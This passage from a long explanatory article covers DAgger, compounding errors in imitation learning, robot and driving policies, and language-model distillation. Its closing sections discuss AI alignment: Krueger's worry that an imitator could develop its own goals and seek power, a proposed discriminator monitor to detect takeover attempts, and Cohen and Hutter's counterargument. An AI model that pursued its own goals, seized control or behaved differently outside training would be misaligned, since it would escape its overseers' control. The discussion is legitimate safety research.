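In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps. Without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy then succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 each for SafeDAgger and behavior cloning. Behavior cloning had received extra demonstrations to match the typical amount of human input, so more data alone did not explain the difference. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because ThriftyDAgger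 used about twice as many human actions per successful training run (44 against 20). Without either the novelty or the risk condition, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in only 49 attempts.

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to look after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and made 7.9 requests for help, compared with 3.0 tasks and 22.1 requests with SafeDAgger. With HG-DAgger, participants skipped the card game to watch all three robots, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10 and behavior cloning in none.

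One weakness of the budget is that its thresholds are percentiles, so the robot flags about the same share of states whether its policy is good or bad. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note more generally that fewer interventions can lower costs but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger also rely on the networks disagreeing in new states, which is not guaranteed. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) used disagreement between models to choose which states to label in a simulated car race. When the fifth of states with the most disagreement were labeled, every training run produced a successful policy, compared with 40% when the same number were chosen at random. But sometimes the models were all confident and wrong, so the method skipped the states where labels were most needed and repeated the same mistake. In a trial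 that began with no data, 30 of 50 rounds failed in similar ways, which the authors suspect was a sign of this problem.

### Robots and cars in 2025 and 2026

Many robots now run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most of these models are trained by supervised learning on recorded examples, which is behavior cloning on a large scale. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that training sets have grown from tens of thousands of remotely operated runs to tens of thousands of hours on many robots, supplemented by human video, simulation and the robots' own attempts.

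Human corrections usually come in after this first stage. *SOP* (2026) describes a system that keeps training a general robot model while robots use it in the real world. HG-DAgger is one of the two algorithms run on that system. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, call DAgger a standard method for reducing compounding errors. They also point to a problem with human labels that better controls cannot fix. People act partly on memory, but many robot policies receive only the last frame or two, so the same image can have different correct labels depending on what happened earlier.

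Some newer methods do not copy corrections exactly. *BEE*, a system for tasks in which an error of a millimeter can ruin the result, combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. It predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent the correction would be in each direction. The policy must stay close to the predicted correction in directions where corrections are consistent, but it can search for better movements in directions where they vary. On three real-world tasks, *BEE* (2026) reports an average score of 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two alternatives, and the lowest rate of human intervention.

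*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025) still describes behavior cloning as the dominant way to train driving policies, and compounding errors as one of its main problems. It surveys closed-loop training as a remedy, in which the policy's own actions determine the situations it trains on. In a simulator, a poor policy can crash without harming anyone. But newer systems drive directly from sensor data, so the simulator has to generate realistic camera images for places the recorded car never went. This is expensive, and a policy may still learn behavior that works only in the simulator.

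### Ross at Google and Waymo

Ross himself went on to work on self-driving cars. According to an undated profile on The Org, a website that lists company staff, he led work at Google and then at Waymo on predicting what other road users will do. The profile lists him as a senior staff software engineer and technical lead for simulation realism at Waymo, where he develops machine learning for simulations that test and train the company's driving system.

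The only paper on self-driving cars in dblp's list of Ross's work, last updated in April 2024, is *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019). A self-driving car may detect far more vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians than it has time to analyze in detail. The paper presents a fast model that ranks them by their likely effect on the car's plan, so that the car can focus its slower, more accurate models on the most important ones.

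The training labels needed no human work. The researchers replayed recorded drives in simulation, where they had time to run the slow models on every road user, and measured how much each one changed the planned path or speed. The ranking model learned from about 54 million planning steps. It combined hand-designed measurements, such as distance and speed, with the output of a neural network that processed a map-like view of the surroundings. In one case, it correctly gave a car that was about to cut in a higher rank than a car closer to the planned path.

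On about 11 million test steps, the model put one of the most relevant road users first 86.88% of the time. Simple rules, based mainly on who would reach the car's path soonest, did so 21.89% of the time. The ranking step took about half a millisecond for thousands of road users. The neural network took about 10 milliseconds, so it ran in parallel, and the ranking used its output from the previous planning cycle.

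This was ordinary supervised learning, not DAgger, with a slow program providing the labels for a fast one. The paper and the profile show that Ross worked on prediction and simulation for self-driving cars, but not whether Waymo trains its driving policy with his earlier algorithms.

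## Compounding errors in later theory, language models and AI alignment (2010–2026)

Theorists long treated the T²ε bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger to behavior cloning. Since 2024 they have clarified when that reason holds, which depends largely on whether the learner can copy the expert at all and whether its actions are discrete choices or continuous quantities such as a steering angle.

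### Behavior cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra studied behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The learner gives each possible action a probability, and its loss at each step is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action.

Adding up these losses over a run measures how improbable the learner finds the expert's whole sequence of choices. Minimizing the total is therefore maximum likelihood estimation on whole runs, and standard theory gives its accuracy. With n recorded runs and a class of |Π| policies that includes the expert's, the gap between the learner's runs and the expert's shrinks like log|Π|/n, whatever the horizon. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

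J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the highest total cost a run can have. If only final success or failure counts, R is 1 and the horizon drops out. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the extra cost grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does when the recovery cost u is constant.

This is compatible with the T²ε bound, which gives the worst case for a given ε. Both proofs consider the learner's first disagreement with the expert. Until then the two are in the same states, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a run, ρ, is the same whichever of them is acting. The extra cost is at most Tρ. Ross and Bagnell replaced ρ with Tε, which can be far too high, while Foster and colleagues bound ρ directly. Suppose T is 1,000 and the learner disagrees with the expert in one run in a hundred, but at every step of that run. Then ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 10,000, ten times the highest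 possible cost, while Tρ is 10.

The result holds only if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy (realizability) and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic penalty returns. An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy, and when every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

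Foster and colleagues also proved that, in the realizable setting, no interactive method can improve on this guarantee for every policy class, even when mistakes are easy to repair. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, behavior cloning did no worse over longer horizons. They still expect interaction to help in practice because of factors their assumptions exclude.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

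One such reason is misspecification, where no policy in the learner's class matches the expert's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* gives the example of a self-driving car that, unlike a human driver, cannot recognize hand gestures at an intersection. More data or computing power won't remove the resulting mistakes, so the learner needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

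Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that the horizon matters again in this setting. Even if some policy in the class is close to the expert, training with log loss may not find it. One reason is that log loss becomes infinite when a policy gives zero probability to something the expert does even once, so training can reject a policy that is almost always right. In their analysis, the squared distance between the learner's runs and the expert's can be about T times that of the best policy in the class. In the worst case, no method that only adds up a loss for each step can avoid this growth, even if it is interactive. An estimator that compares whole runs avoids it but is impractical to compute. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because it concerns cost and depends on u.

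An experiment by Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) in *To Distill or Decide?*, which Bagnell co-wrote, supports this explanation. They trained experts with full knowledge of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid. The learners had to copy these experts from partial observations, normally the last three frames, so they could not always tell what the expert was responding to. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted the scores for run length and for errors in predicting actions. Behavior cloning fell further behind the expert as the horizon grew, and DAgger showed a weaker effect. Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon had little effect on similar tasks with a realizable expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of demonstrations, though this compares two sets of experiments and was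 not tested in a single controlled one.

### Continuous actions

The 2010 and 2024 results also assume that the learner can match the expert's action exactly. That is reasonable for the buttons of a video game, but a learned steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. If any difference counts as an error, ε is close to 1 and the T²ε bound is useless.

The result is worse if error is measured instead by the size of the difference between the imitator's action and the expert's. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which errors grow exponentially with T. The tasks look benign because the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. Yet every smooth, deterministic imitator can fail on them, whatever algorithm produced it.

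The proof considers two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of one such system, applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The proof is closely related to the argument for interaction in Ross's thesis, in which identical recordings require opposite corrections.

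These are worst cases. Behavior cloning works if the expert's runs vary enough to cover the area around the usual path. More complicated policies can also avoid the worst case if the system is stable by itself. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which every method that learns only from the expert's recordings fails.

### Predicting several actions at once

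Most current robot policies use one of these more complicated forms, action chunking. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation and executes some or all of it before the next observation.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks of actions prevent exponential error growth in stable systems. A policy that observes the system at every step can react wrongly to its own small deviation and make it larger. Executing a chunk without new observations gives the system time to settle.

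For unstable systems, they add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations so that the recordings include corrections. This doesn't require repeated rounds with the expert, which weakens the practical case for DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies often performed badly and so collected less useful data.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that much of the benefit of chunking comes from using old observations. They compared chunking with a "delayed" policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. An earlier state has usually drifted less from the demonstrations, so the policy may predict the expert's action from it more accurately. In their theoretical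 model, error over T steps can grow like 2^T for an ordinary policy, but only like (k + 1)^(T/k) for a chunk or delay of k steps, provided the policy can predict that far ahead. With direct control of position, error grows much more slowly, like T² for an ordinary policy and T²/k for the other two.

Delay also helps a policy imitate human habits, such as the pause people made in one task before pulling open a drawer. A policy whose only input is the current image cannot determine how long it has already waited, but a delayed policy can learn when the pause ends.

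On a set of 90 simulated tasks, ordinary policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked ones 89.2% and delayed ones 94.0%. On a harder task that involved hanging up a tool, delayed policies succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for chunked policies and 28.0% for ordinary ones. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policies' success rate to 71.8%, which suggests that chunking also benefits from combining several different predictions.

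### Language models and their own text

Language models learn to write much as ALVINN learned to drive. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the experts are the people who wrote the training text. Pretraining is therefore behavior cloning. The model always continues human text in training but continues its own text in use, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias.

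In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy called scheduled sampling. During training, it replaces some of the correct earlier words with the model's own guesses, more often as training goes on. But the label is still the next word of the original text, which may no longer fit. If the original is "the train was late" and the model guesses "late" as the second word, the label for the third word is still "was", so the model learns to write "the late was". In DAgger, the expert would give a new label for the changed text.

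On-policy distillation does provide new labels, from a stronger language model that acts as the teacher:

1. The student model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

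This is DAgger's loop with a teacher that can label every token cheaply. A common version, which *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, minimizes

E[log(π_S(x)/π_T(x))], averaged over texts x that the student writes,

where π_S(x) and π_T(x) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the whole text. The student pays a high price for text that the teacher finds improbable, but little for never trying some of the teacher's other good answers. Unlike DAgger, the usual procedure trains on fresh answers instead of keeping all the old ones, so DAgger's proof does not carry over directly.

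Some later papers explicitly draw on the 2010 analysis. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst case for a student trained only on the teacher's text, in which the difference between their outputs can grow with the square of the text's length.

The teacher's labels, like a human expert's, are only as good as its judgment in states it would not have reached itself. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) addresses this problem by first training the teacher to continue text that the student has begun. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) has the teacher write several tokens from selected points, which gives a steadier signal than one token. But each extra token takes the text further from what the student would have written, so there is a best length for these continuations.

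*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested whether a teacher model can recover from a student's mistakes when the models act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. It let the teacher take over late in the student's runs, at states where the two disagreed most. The teacher could still finish tasks from there, and in every environment it did better than the student had from the same states. Compounding error therefore cannot fully explain the failures of on-policy distillation with agents. A teacher may be able to rescue a task and still give poor guidance when it only scores the student's tokens one at a time.

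### Does a long answer have to fail?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used a simple version of compounding error to argue that language models of this kind have a fundamental limit. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

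The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that errors are never repaired. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, it sets the recovery cost u at its maximum. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of correcting itself at each later token. The share of time it spends on a wrong track then levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, as the answer gets longer. A model can make this kind of repair by checking a calculation or rerunning a failed program, but not after an action such as sending an irreversible payment.

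The takeover experiment in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* is relevant to this assumption because u is defined by what happens when the expert takes over after a mistake. Evidently, the task could still be completed after many of the student's errors. But the student did worse than the teacher from the same states, so recovery also depends on the model's own ability.

Results on longer tasks are consistent with this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching about an hour. In LeCun's formula, the length at which half of all answers are correct is about 0.69/e. A rise this large means that models now make far fewer fatal errors, recover from more errors, or both, but METR's figures do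 not separate these explanations. The limit on task length has risen quickly, although any given model still fails more often on longer tasks.

### Copying people as a route to safe AI

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, see imitation as a comparatively safe way to build capable systems. A system that does only what a person would do should be as restrained as that person. Distribution shift threatens this plan because one mistake could put the system in a situation that no demonstration covers.

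Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed a learner for this problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It never needs to restart the environment, and it keeps learning while in use. The learner begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model that is still reasonably probable. These minimums often add up to less than 1, and the learner lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability.

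For example, suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator will turn left with 70% probability and right with 30%, while another predicts 50% for each. The learner turns left with 50% probability and right with 30%, the lower of the two predictions for each, and defers the remaining 20% of the time. Robots that ask for help when their networks disagree work on a similar principle, but without a comparable proof.

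Cohen and colleagues proved that the learner defers less and less often and that, with high probability, an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the learner in charge. In a toy simulation, the learner recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if the suggestions stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

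The theorem is much weaker than the simulation suggests. With the toy example's settings, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of a bad event is below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing that event is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), even for a single step. The proof also assumes realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is on the learner's list, which the paper concedes is infeasible in many settings. Someone must also set the threshold for "reasonably probable" without knowing the true model's initial weight.

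### The dispute over imitation

David Krueger raised a different worry in a 2019 forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. He argued that people make decisions partly by planning, so a good imitator may learn to plan too, but is unlikely to plan exactly as they do. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, while the imitator learns a simpler process with no such limit. The imitator could then pursue goals of its own and seek power to achieve them. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered and listed some counterarguments, including that small errors in the copy may be harmless and that developers might choose models that cannot plan this way.

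In the discussion under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one commenter proposed training a second model to distinguish the imitator from the human. The commenter argued that an attempt to seize control would look so unlike the human's behavior that this model should detect it. Krueger replied that such close imitation was unrealistic for systems built in the coming decades.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject his argument and five similar ones. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they had it, so an imitator that did both would be a very poor imitation. They also respond to the idea that a part of the system might seize power to make better predictions. They argue that such a part would learn from experience that its choices affect only the computation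 it belongs to, so it would have no reason to form a more complicated theory in which those choices affect the outside world.

This is a good reason to expect an accurate imitator not to take over. It is less reassuring about an inaccurate one, since demonstrations rarely include a chance to seize control. The argument also applies only to pure imitation, and developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which can reward behavior that no person demonstrated.

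Later writers made these applications to alignment, while Ross's papers deal with control and prediction. His analysis covers the distribution shift in this dispute and shows why good performance on human recordings is not enough. It does not cover a flawed expert, because every bound is relative to the expert's own performance, J(π*), so a perfect copy of a reckless driver satisfies it. It also does not cover a learner that matches the expert for the wrong reasons. DAgger compares actions in the states that come up during training. A system that copied people only during training would have an error rate of zero there, and the theorem would not limit what it did afterwards.
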